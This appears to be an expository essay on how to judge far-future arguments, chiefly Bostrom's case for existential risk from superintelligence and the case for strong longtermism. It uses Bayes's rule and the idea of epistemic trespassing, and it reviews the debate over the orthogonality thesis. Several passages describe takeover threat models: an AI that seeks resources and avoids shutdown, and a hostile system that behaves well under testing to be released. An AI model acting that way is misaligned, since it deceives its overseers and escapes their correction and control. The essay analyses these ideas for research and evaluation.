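# Judging arguments about the far future when no single field has authority

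## The arguments and what it takes to refute one

Arguments about the far future use things people can study today to draw conclusions about the coming centuries, or about what people ought to do for the sake of those centuries. Two have been especially influential. In *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that machines far more intelligent than people could wipe humanity out or permanently wreck its prospects. Two other Oxford philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argued that effects on the far future are often what matters most about our actions. Each argument needs premises from several fields, including computer science, economics and philosophy, and no single field has authority over the whole. Someone deciding whether to act on such an argument therefore cannot just ask the relevant expert. A sensible first step is to list the argument's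 premises, so that there are specific claims to check.

### Bostrom's argument

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He spread his case over several chapters, with a short outline of it in the eighth. Put together, it comes to roughly this:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and it is somewhat likely that they will do so this century.
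2. The first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to take over the world.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
4. Unless its makers take special care, the first superintelligence may well have a final goal that leaves out most of what people value.
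5. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. This is the claim of instrumental convergence.
6. Controlling what a superintelligence does looks quite difficult, and people will probably get only one attempt.

Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating machine superintelligence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

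The claim about a decisive advantage depends on how fast a system's intelligence grows. Bostrom modelled the rate of growth as the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by how hard it is to improve. If the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and the difficulty stays at a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty falls as the system improves, growth is even faster. In one of his illustrations of this case, the system becomes a thousand times more capable in under eighteen months. He compared such speeds with the gaps between leader and runner-up in six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellite. The gaps ranged from about one month to sixty. If going from human level to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leading project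 will probably finish before any other starts. If it takes decades, several projects could be making the transition at the same time. Bostrom thought a slow transition less likely but did not rule it out.

People often treat the third and fourth premises as one, but the argument needs both. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom (2012) first set out the thesis in full in *The Superintelligent Will*, and he added in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. He needed a further reason to get from "a superintelligence could want anything" to "the first one may want something terrible", and he argued that simple goals are easier to program. For example, counting the digits of pi is easier to specify in code than human flourishing.

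Instrumental convergence then makes an odd goal dangerous. A machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi has a reason to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off, because both let it compute more digits. The standard example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) used it a decade before the book. People could threaten such a machine, and it could use the atoms in their bodies.

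The list deliberately omits the claim that a big breakthrough in AI was close, because Bostrom stated that this was no part of his argument. A critic who showed in 2014 that superintelligence was fifty years off would not have weakened the argument.

Bostrom did not present any of this as settled either. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he wrote in the preface, and he thought it likely that he had missed considerations important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. This warning helps an evaluator less than it might seem to, because it doesn't identify which points are wrong. He also thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse, including the default view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being. Since Bostrom expected mistakes, a critic who finds one in *Superintelligence* still has to show that it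 matters.

### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned that the long-term future goes well. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it as making the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time", which leaves room for other priorities. Strong longtermism goes further: in many situations, effects on the far future are what matter most about our actions. "Far" can mean anything more than a hundred years away. The case that Greaves and MacAskill (2019), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, made for it has four premises:

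1. The expected number of future people is vast, at least 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion).
2. All the consequences of an action matter equally, whenever they occur.
3. Some actions open to people now can be expected to make the far future better.
4. The expected far-future benefit of the best of those actions is much larger than the benefit of the best action aimed at the near future.

The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from assuming a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years. That is ten million centuries. With ten billion people in each, it makes 10¹⁷ people, and 1 per cent of that is 10¹⁵. This number is "expected" in the sense that a 1 per cent lottery chance of £300 has an expected value of £3. It is not a prediction that a quadrillion people will live, because on these numbers the most likely outcome could still be a fairly early end.

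The second premise is that a person's well-being should not count for less merely because that person lives later. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would fail if the weight given to well-being fell by even 1 per cent each year.

One worry about the third premise is that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, answer it with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy green. The ball rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction is one such hole, and a world under the permanent control of a machine with bad goals is another. If people can change the odds of ending up in one such state or another, the effect lasts.

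Whether the benefits are large enough is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic has changed. When Greaves and MacAskill (2021) revised the paper, they replaced 10¹⁵ with three estimates: a main one of 10²⁴, which allows for settling other star systems, a low one of 10¹⁸, and a restricted one of 10¹⁴ for people who will grant only an Earthbound future of about a million years. Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Against that they set their estimates of the lives, or the equivalent in value, that $100 would save in other ways:

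| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, every option beats bednets by an enormous margin. In the last column, only AI spending does, and pandemic spending just misses. If the original 10¹⁵ is restored, the pandemic figure rises to 0.2, which beats bednets comfortably. Whether the pandemic row supports the conclusion therefore depends on a factor of ten in a number nobody can measure.

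The AI row holds at every estimate, but its inputs have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. So at the cautious end, the case for strong longtermism depends on an argument close to Bostrom's.

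The revision also makes criticisms of the paper harder to assess. Karri Heikkinen, writing in 2022, found that the paper had changed while he was answering it, and he kept to the 2019 text. He thought nothing important in his argument depended on the difference. Other objections might well depend on it, so readers of a criticism of either argument need to know which version it addresses.

### Four ways to attack an argument

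A critic can show that a premise is false. If research established that AI systems can only improve slowly, with many projects remaining about equally advanced throughout, Bostrom's claim about a decisive advantage would fail, at least in the form he gave it. The critic also has to check that the argument needs the premise. Greaves and MacAskill assume for convenience that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, then argue that their case holds without this assumption. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower orthogonality thesis than Bostrom's, so an objection to the broad thesis may not refute the narrower one.

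Some errors do no damage to an argument. To illustrate discounting, the 2019 paper reports that if well-being loses 1 per cent of its weight each year, the whole infinite future after the first century is worth about a third of that first century. The correct figure is nearly three fifths; a bit over a third is that later period's share of the total. The example is meant to show that discounting would defeat the argument, and it shows this equally well with the right number.

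A critic can also show that a premise is unsupported without showing that it is false. Bostrom did this to an argument from his own side. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that, because evolution produced intelligence, engineers could be confident of doing so soon. Bostrom estimated that rerunning the relevant evolution on computers within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, far beyond any machine then in sight. A more efficient search would need less, but he could not say whether it would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. He added that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so its evolution here reveals little about how hard it was. These objections remove one reason for thinking superintelligence is close, but they do not show that it is infeasible. Bostrom rested the claim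 of feasibility on other grounds, such as the existence of the brain as a model to copy.

A critic can also grant the premises and show that the conclusion does not follow. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted online in 2018, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: competence at nearly all human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at planning and prediction. The growth equation requires a measurable quantity, while orthogonality is most plausible for skill at planning. If the word changes meaning between premises, each premise could be true in its own sense and the conclusion would still be unproved. (One reader replied that a machine might improve itself along several variables at once, which somewhat weakens the point about the equation.) A milder objection is that the premises support a weaker conclusion than the author wants. Greaves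 and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism.

All of these count as refutations, because each shows that the argument fails and where. The remaining method is to show on other grounds that the conclusion is false. Zeno argued that Achilles could never catch the tortoise. Everyone knew that he could, so they knew there was a mistake in the reasoning long before mathematicians could explain what it was.

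This method is rarely available for the far future, which nobody can observe. A record of past cases will not build up either, since an existential catastrophe removes the chance to try again. As Bostrom put it, the number of such failures will be "either zero or one". He also concludes only that catastrophe is a plausible outcome of building a superintelligence, and a good outcome would not show that catastrophe had never been plausible. Strong longtermism is even harder to test against events because it is partly a claim about value. A critic can argue that it has unacceptable consequences, such as staking everything on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but its defenders can dispute that those consequences are unacceptable.

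Without the direct check, a lot depends on who carries the burden of proof. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that, given their first two premises, people should lean towards strong longtermism until some objection "proves damning". In 2021 they added that an objection about tractability succeeds only if every option open to society has a negligible effect on the far future and it is nearly certain that no better option will ever turn up. These rules strongly favour longtermism, and an evaluator does not have to accept them. Someone who doubts the figures in the AI row does not have to prove that the true effect is zero, and need only point out that nobody has given much reason to believe the figures.

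### Bayes's rule

Few of these attacks settle a question outright. Most of them, like most new evidence, should move an evaluator's confidence by some amount, and Bayes's rule gives the amount. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the observation is striking.

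Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that a certain AI system would turn on its makers once it was strong enough. The system then behaves well through months of testing. If a dangerous system would pass such tests 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third. The odds fall to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8 per cent. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent system with hostile goals would also behave well, because good behaviour is how it gets released. On that view, a dangerous system would also pass 90 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. The two sides disagree about one number, the chance that a dangerous system would pass, and it is much better to argue about that than about whether the tests were "reassuring".

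Under this rule, when someone shows that a premise is unsupported, the evaluator removes whatever weight the bad evidence had added. That returns the evaluator to the earlier odds, which may be low but are not zero.

The evaluator's tasks come in roughly this order. The first is to write out the premises, identify the field that can test each one, and learn what people who know those fields think. The next is to ask reviewers who have some reason to look for flaws to assess the whole argument. The evaluator then works out in advance which observations would be more probable if the argument were right than if it were wrong, and updates when the results arrive. The last tasks are to weigh the published criticisms, decide what it shows if none of them is decisive, and settle on a probability good enough to act on.

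## Splitting the argument into premises and finding the field for each

There is little point in asking one specialist whether *Superintelligence* is right. A computer scientist can check the claims about computing, and an economist can check the claims about technology races, but someone first has to find those claims in a long book and write them down. People who have tried this have produced quite different lists.

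### Two lists from one book

The online critic of 2018 who found three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book also complained that Bostrom is often vague about what he is arguing, but still drew seven premises from the book. Four lead to a prediction: a superintelligence is likely within decades or centuries; one such machine is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage; it would then take most of the resources in the reachable universe; and it would probably use them in ways that conflict with human values. The other three lead from the prediction to a recommendation: work on AI safety has a real chance of reducing the danger; such work therefore has exceptionally high expected value; and effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) should put a large share of their resources into whatever has the highest expected value. The critic admitted that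 Bostrom hardly discusses the last two, which come from the way other people use his book.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a much narrower list. He ascribes eight propositions to Bostrom and adds one of his own, and most of them concern a single event, the "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself. He provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would take over the world, and he leaves the question of its goals to future work. This lets him concentrate on the growth equation, particularly how hard it is for a system to improve itself.

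Where Bostrom held the difficulty constant or let it fall, Benthall lets it rise along with intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

All four constants are positive. As *I* gets large, *b* and *d* stop mattering and the rate of growth approaches *a*/*c*. Growth at a fixed rate is linear, so there is no explosion.

Benthall tests whether the difficulty rises by looking at prediction, which he takes to be part of any kind of intelligence. A system that predicts by Bayes's rule could improve the accuracy of its calculations, its speed, its starting probabilities or its data. Its accuracy can't improve once its calculations are exact, and its hardware limits its speed. Its starting probabilities are whatever it believed before it learned anything, so Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way of improving them. That leaves better data and faster hardware, which the system has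 to get from the world around it.

Statistics can't settle how fast a clever program could buy, build or steal hardware and data, but economists, chip engineers and security researchers know something about it. Benthall accepts that he can assume nothing about data collection without a model of the system's surroundings. Even if growth is linear, one project might still leave all the others behind if *a*/*c* is large. Whether its lead would be big enough depends on the claim about world takeover that Benthall set aside. His statistics therefore can't support his conclusion that concern about this outcome is "misplaced".

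An evaluator who worked from Benthall's list would mostly consult statisticians and computer scientists. One who used the seven-premise list would need a strategist, a moral philosopher, and someone who knows whether research funding achieves anything. They would also seem to need an astronomer, but not if the worry is human extinction, since a machine could kill everyone without leaving the Earth. Neither list includes the orthogonality thesis as a separate item, so a reader could work through either without noticing that the thesis raises a question for philosophers.

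It helps to settle the conclusion first and then drop every premise it doesn't need. Each remaining premise should be small enough for someone to investigate. "A superintelligence is likely to gain a decisive advantage" is too big because it combines claims about how fast intelligence grows, how far ahead of its rivals a project would get, and what it takes to overpower a government. A specialist asked to judge the whole premise will answer only the part they know about.

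### The fields for each premise

The six premises in the earlier outline of Bostrom's argument belong roughly to the following fields, though many of these assignments are debatable.

| Premise | Fields | Evidence they use | What no field covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build a superintelligence, and it is somewhat likely that they will this century | Machine learning, chip engineering, neuroscience, economics of research | Test scores, trends in computing power and spending, studies of the brain | How scores on existing tests relate to ability in virtually every domain |
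| The first one might well gain a decisive advantage | Economics of innovation, international relations, military history, computer security | Returns on research effort, gaps between rivals in past races, past wars and break-ins | How much power over governments extra intelligence brings |
| Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Philosophy of mind, decision theory, metaethics (what moral claims are, and whether any are true) | Arguments and counterexamples, formal models of agents | Whether the machines people actually build resemble the models |
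| The first one's goal may well leave out most of what people value | Machine learning, moral philosophy, psychology | Experiments on what AI systems pursue, studies of what people care about | Which goals training would give a system far more capable than any that exists |
| Agents with different goals would seek many of the same means | Decision theory, game theory, machine learning | Theorems about ideal agents, experiments on existing systems | At what point a search for resources starts to harm people |
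| Control looks quite difficult, and people will probably get one attempt | Computer security, safety engineering, political science | Attacks on safeguards, accident investigations, the history of cooperation between rivals | Whether safeguards that hold a weaker system would hold one that can outwit its testers |

Machine learning appears in half the rows, but always alongside another field. A machine learning researcher's knowledge is therefore relevant to much of Bostrom's argument but does not settle any single premise.

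Many people have written about the questions in the last column, but no profession trains people to answer them. Nearly all of these questions are about how far a finding about existing things applies to something nobody has built, so another specialist in existing things won't help much.

### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) explains what goes wrong when experts answer questions of this kind. He defines a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow, so a field need not match any university department. On his account, experts in a field have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. They can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

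A question becomes hybridized, in Ballantyne's term, when answering it takes evidence from two or more fields, or skills from two or more fields, or both. Bostrom's argument contains all of these cases:

- **Evidence:** an estimate of how soon people could copy a brain in software needs data from both neuroscience and chip design.
- **Skills:** the record of what an AI system did may be a single body of evidence, but deciding whether the system was "seeking resources" takes skill in both machine learning and decision theory.
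- **Both:** the claim about world takeover needs evidence and skills from about as many fields as anyone cares to name.

Experts trespass when they judge a question without the evidence or skills that another field would supply. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one of them for chemistry, and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions about other people's fields, but not to their looking into those fields. He argues that experts who realise they are trespassing have a reason to become less confident, unless they have one of three defences.

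An expert might defend ignoring another field by saying that it has nothing relevant to offer. This defence works against astrology but works badly elsewhere, because outsiders are much too quick to decide that a field is worthless. The expert might also say that their own evidence settles the matter, but if it did, competent people would probably not still be arguing about it.

The most common defence is probably that the expert's skills carry over, and psychologists have some evidence on this. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the two tasks were very similar, and skills often don't carry over to tasks that differ more. Children in Brazil who could do the arithmetic for selling peanuts in the street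 could not solve similar problems on paper in a classroom. Ballantyne concludes that experts should doubt that their skills have carried over unless they have a track record in the new field or know that its problems have the same underlying structure. Even then, they would lack the other field's evidence.

A theorem in decision theory about what ideal agents would do applies to a trained AI system if the system's preferences are as consistent as the theorem assumes. Proving the theorem doesn't show that they are, so somebody has to check that separately.

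An expert without a defence can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, but few people do. An expert can also retreat to a narrower question, although that question may also span more than one field. Even the seemingly metaphysical question of whether free will is compatible with determinism involves psychology, because psychologists study the intuitions that metaphysicians rely on.

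In a footnote, Ballantyne also counts a statement like "if some other field shows that *p* is true, then *q* follows" as a claim within the expert's own field. Benthall did much the same when he provisionally accepted the premise about world takeover. This method suits long arguments very well, because a good list of premises lets each specialist make conditional claims of this kind without anyone having to vouch for the whole argument.

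For the questions that remain, Ballantyne advises never trespassing alone. An answer is more reasonable to believe if a colleague from the other field has tested it and found it plausible. He admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether that colleague is representative of the field.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think an outsider also needs a sense of whom to defer to and how cautiously to dissent, which people get from long experience in a field. A philosopher who reads a hundred machine learning papers may understand every one and still not know which results researchers privately ignore.

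Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to decide that somebody is a trespasser. Communities of experts mostly certify their own members, so a group can occupy a subject without knowing much about it. He calls this epistemic squatting, and his examples include string theory and a school of macroeconomics. Each side of the dispute over AI risk could accuse the other of squatting. Philosophers who write about superintelligence have few outsiders to check them, and people who build AI systems sometimes talk as if nobody else could judge the dangers.

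Smith also complains that Ballantyne ignores what outsiders contribute. He cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. Novel ideas can be wrong, so the study is a better reason to ask outsiders for objections than to accept their verdicts.

Much boundary crossing may not be trespassing. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, describes a blood specialist who rejects a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient cannot get enough nutrition. The blood specialist changes the cancer treatment without claiming expertise in cancer. Similarly, a chip engineer who shows that a scenario needs more electricity than the world produces has not trespassed on philosophy, even if a philosopher's argument fails as a result.

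*Epistemic Trespassing* offers little help to an evaluator with no special training who wants to tell who is trespassing, since it is addressed mainly to experts who recognise their own position. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors often can tell, from a witness's credentials and track record. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is much more pessimistic, because identifying a trespasser requires knowing where the fields end and whether skills carry over between them, and that takes expertise too. Courtrooms are the easier case, because a forensic chemist has a recognised qualification and a history of past cases. Nobody has a qualification in the last column of the table, or a record of correct predictions about machine takeovers. There, an evaluator can learn more by asking each expert which parts of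 an answer rest on their own field's evidence and which parts they are assuming.

### When a word changes meaning between premises

Even when each specialist finds the premise in their own field sound, the argument can still fail if the specialists understood a shared word differently.

The word "goal" is likely to change meaning between premises. In machine learning it often means the score that a training procedure tries to raise. In decision theory it means a ranking of outcomes that accounts for an agent's choices. In ordinary speech it means something a person wants and might reconsider. Bostrom's point that simple goals are easier to program is plausible for scores, while instrumental convergence is plausible for an agent that ranks all the outcomes in the world and acts on the ranking. But training a program on a score does not guarantee that it will rank the whole world by that score,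 so both premises could be true even if no machine fits both.

"Agent" has the same problem. An economist may treat a company as an agent. A programmer may use the word for any software that picks actions, including a program that navigates a simulated maze, while many philosophers reserve it for beings that act for reasons. Even "can" may shift in meaning during an argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the orthogonality thesis as a mere theoretical possibility and then using it as a stronger claim, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument allows.

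The check is tedious but simple. The evaluator picks one definition, writes it out in full wherever the word occurs, and sends the premises back to the specialists. Some who agreed to the original wording may object once the definition is spelled out.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) ran this check on "intelligence" in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduced the argument to two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

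The philosophers Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each can use "intelligence" in its own sense. The premise about losing control is about general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow when the premises use different meanings, so they try each meaning in both premises.

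They start with general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. Someone whose parents raised them to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was silly. A mind that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain should presumably be able to do the same. If so, it is no longer obvious that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Instrumental intelligence raises a different problem. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to recognize that it can't win if somebody switches it off. That requires stepping outside the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. An adult does something similar when deciding to let a small child win at chess. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that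 a program could recognize that killing everyone would improve its chances, but could not consider whether some things matter more than Go.

Häggström (2021) replied two months later in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He is a mathematician who has long defended the argument, and he holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. On his view, a superintelligent paperclip maker could think about ethics as well as anyone, but doing so would not change its goal. If it considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

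This makes the line look much less arbitrary. The machine can consider any fact, but it judges them all by one standard. Häggström adds that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "bad" means "fewer wins at Go" to the Go program, then the statement that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false in that sense, and a very clever program will not accept it.

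He allows exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts a new goal, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip maker would then rewrite its own goal, because that would result in more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström is more convincing in this exchange, at least on whether "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. As Müller and Cannon point out, people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another, and a machine with only one final goal has no such conflict to prompt reflection.

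Häggström concedes that his reasoning mostly fails if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and if knowing them compels a mind to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that they all hold. He argues that since nobody can be certain that they do, some risk remains and his conclusion stands. This standard is very easy to meet, because almost any coherent scenario carries some risk. He puts the risk at about 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but that estimate doesn't come from this argument. Machines that acted on moral truths might still be bad for us. If those truths required maximising pleasure, the machines might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

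The other difficulty is the meaning of "goal". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why the paperclip maker could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He now admits that this is a bit circular. It also sets a very demanding standard, since a machine has a final goal in this sense only if ordinary reflection would never change it.

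The orthogonality thesis, as a claim about what is possible, may well hold under that definition. But under the same definition, Bostrom's separate premise about the first superintelligence becomes a claim that developers may well build a machine whose terrible goal no ordinary reflection would shift. Philosophers cannot settle whether developers will do this. Stuart Armstrong, who defends a narrower orthogonality thesis, pointed out to Häggström that there are possibilities in between. A machine's goals might drift as it reflects and then settle at one of several stable points, so that developers could steer it towards some goals but not others. Whether real systems drift like this is a question for experiments in machine learning. The objection began as a point of logic, but it now raises an empirical question that the two-premise version of the argument leaves out.

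The two-premise version also leaves out the premises that make Bostrom's catastrophe plausible, about which goals are easy to program and what nearly every agent would want as a means to its goals. When one of the pair posted a summary online for readers to criticise, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the first premise was only that superintelligence is "possible". That premise can only support the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible.

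### Separating morals from forecasts in strong longtermism

Judging the case for strong longtermism also requires separating claims about what will happen from claims about what matters, because demographers have no authority on what matters and moral philosophers have none on how long civilisation will last.

Some premises are easy to sort. The claim that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur, is a moral one. The expected number of future people is a forecast that draws on demography, astronomy and the study of extinction risks. The claim that anyone can make the far future better is also a forecast, about the effects of policies. Economists test such effects with trials and before-and-after comparisons. These methods can follow a policy for some decades, which leaves a gap of at least several centuries between the last measurements and the far future.

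The premise that compares far-future benefits with near-term ones needs splitting further, because it combines three kinds of claim. The first is a set of estimates of what a given sum of money would achieve. The second is the moral claim that preventing extinction is something like saving the lives of everyone who would otherwise never be born. This claim belongs to population ethics, which studies the value of bringing people into existence. A philosopher who sees no loss in a person's never existing can accept every forecast about asteroids and still deny that the benefit is as large as the resulting figure. The third is an assumption from decision theory, that people should go by expected value even when most of it comes from unlikely outcomes.

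The wording needs as much care here as it does in Bostrom's argument. The moral premise that all consequences matter equally is about well-being, whereas an economist who discounts future costs and benefits by 3 per cent a year is usually discounting money. Part of the 3 per cent may reflect a forecast that people will be richer later, so that an extra pound will do less for them. Part may allow for the chance that they won't exist. Only a discount on well-being itself, purely because it comes later, contradicts the premise. If a survey asked economists whether they discount the future, many would say yes for reasons that have no bearing on the premise.

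The word "expected" can mislead in the same way. A demographer asked how many people she expects to live after us will probably give the figure she thinks most likely, but the argument needs the probability-weighted average. An evaluator should therefore ask her for the probabilities of several futures, including the very long ones, and do the averaging separately.

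## Why no discipline answers the whole question

Specialists study most of the premises in Bostrom's argument and in the case for strong longtermism. But no discipline that outsiders defer to has yet grown up around the two arguments, the way climate science grew up around global warming.

### Forecasts and explanations

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, asked when people might build "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose staff had spent years on the subject. He listed the questions they had worked on and the fields that each one draws on:

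| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Are AI capabilities getting more impressive over time? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with animal and human brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do AI capabilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| What would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task, judging by past systems? | AI, curve-fitting |
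| What should someone predict who knows only how many years, researchers and dollars have gone into AI? | Philosophy, probability |
| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| What has hype about AI been like in the past? | History |

Most of these are hybridized questions in Ballantyne's sense, but even perfect answers to them would still have to be combined. Open Philanthropy found outside reviewers for several of its reports: machine learning researchers reviewed the one that compares the training of AI with the brain, neuroscientists advised on how much computing a brain does, and economists reviewed the one on growth. Karnofsky then combined the results himself, although they differed widely. The comparison with brains implied about an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, while the forecast based only on the time, researchers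 and money put into AI gave 20 per cent. He used the lower figure mainly to judge who carried the burden of proof, and settled on a probability of about two thirds. That may be a sensible way to treat the two numbers, but no profession could have told him with authority that it was wrong.

Karnofsky also doubted that such questions suit an academic field. Academics often look for general explanations, but "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe this century?" calls for a particular prediction, like those the FiveThirtyEight election model made about who would win. Political scientists study how governments and constituents interact. Similarly, academic economists ask why recessions exist, while traders bet on whether a price will rise. Development economists look for the causes of poverty, while the charity evaluator GiveWell, where Karnofsky used to work, asks which charity helps people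 most per dollar.

In a footnote, he mentions climate scientists as an exception because they put a great deal of effort into forecasting, so universities can support work on prediction. But climate scientists have well-tested physics and a long record of measurements, and election forecasters find out every few years how accurate they were. Someone forecasting a machine takeover has neither advantage, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the kind of question being asked.

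Even the people who build AI know only part of what is needed to forecast its future, and forecasting is a different activity from building. Karnofsky compares relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. He also saw signs that AI researchers were not thinking very hard about forecasting.

### What earns an economist a job

Economists study growth, competition and decisions about the future, so they ought to have a lot to say about both arguments. The economists Noy and Noy (2022) argue in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* that their profession's taste in methods keeps it from addressing them. Borrowing George Akerlof's term "hardness", they describe a preference for mathematics over words, numbers over interviews, and proof of cause and effect over description.

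On one account, a respectable economics paper has to be a general mathematical theory, an estimate of what some event or policy caused, or a model of a particular system that uses such estimates. None of these suits the far future very well. Theorists prize generality, so they have little reason to study, for example, how China regulates AI research. Estimates of cause and effect need large datasets, and most of those begin in the 1980s or 1990s. Reviewers dislike work that leans on expert forecasts. Promotion depends heavily on five journals, controlled mostly by editors from a handful of American departments. Economists also rarely write books, although a persuasive account of a new and complex problem often needs one, as Bostrom's did.

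The same taste affects the long-term research that economists do publish. William Nordhaus's pioneering climate model calculates the damage from warming as

*D* = 0.00236 × (Δ*T*)²

where Δ*T* is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius, and *D* is the share of world output lost. Three degrees of warming would cost about 2 per cent of output, and six degrees about 8.5 per cent. The formula is easy to work with, but it allows for no uncertainty about the 0.00236 and no small chance of disaster. According to Noy and Noy, low estimates of climate damage angered researchers in other disciplines and helped push economists to the margins of work on cutting emissions at the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. So even a mature international body can end up with a discipline half missing.

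Their explanation is plausible, though it rests partly on their own impressions of the profession. They accept that most economists have not heard of longtermism, and that governments and bodies like the World Bank show little interest in it. But they argue that publicity and money would not be enough, because most economists would rather have a paper in a top-five journal than a large research grant. They also cite a survey in which a majority of economists wanted more interdisciplinary research, and more work on important questions even if it were somewhat less rigorous. If they are right, what their colleagues will reward holds economists back more than their own beliefs do.

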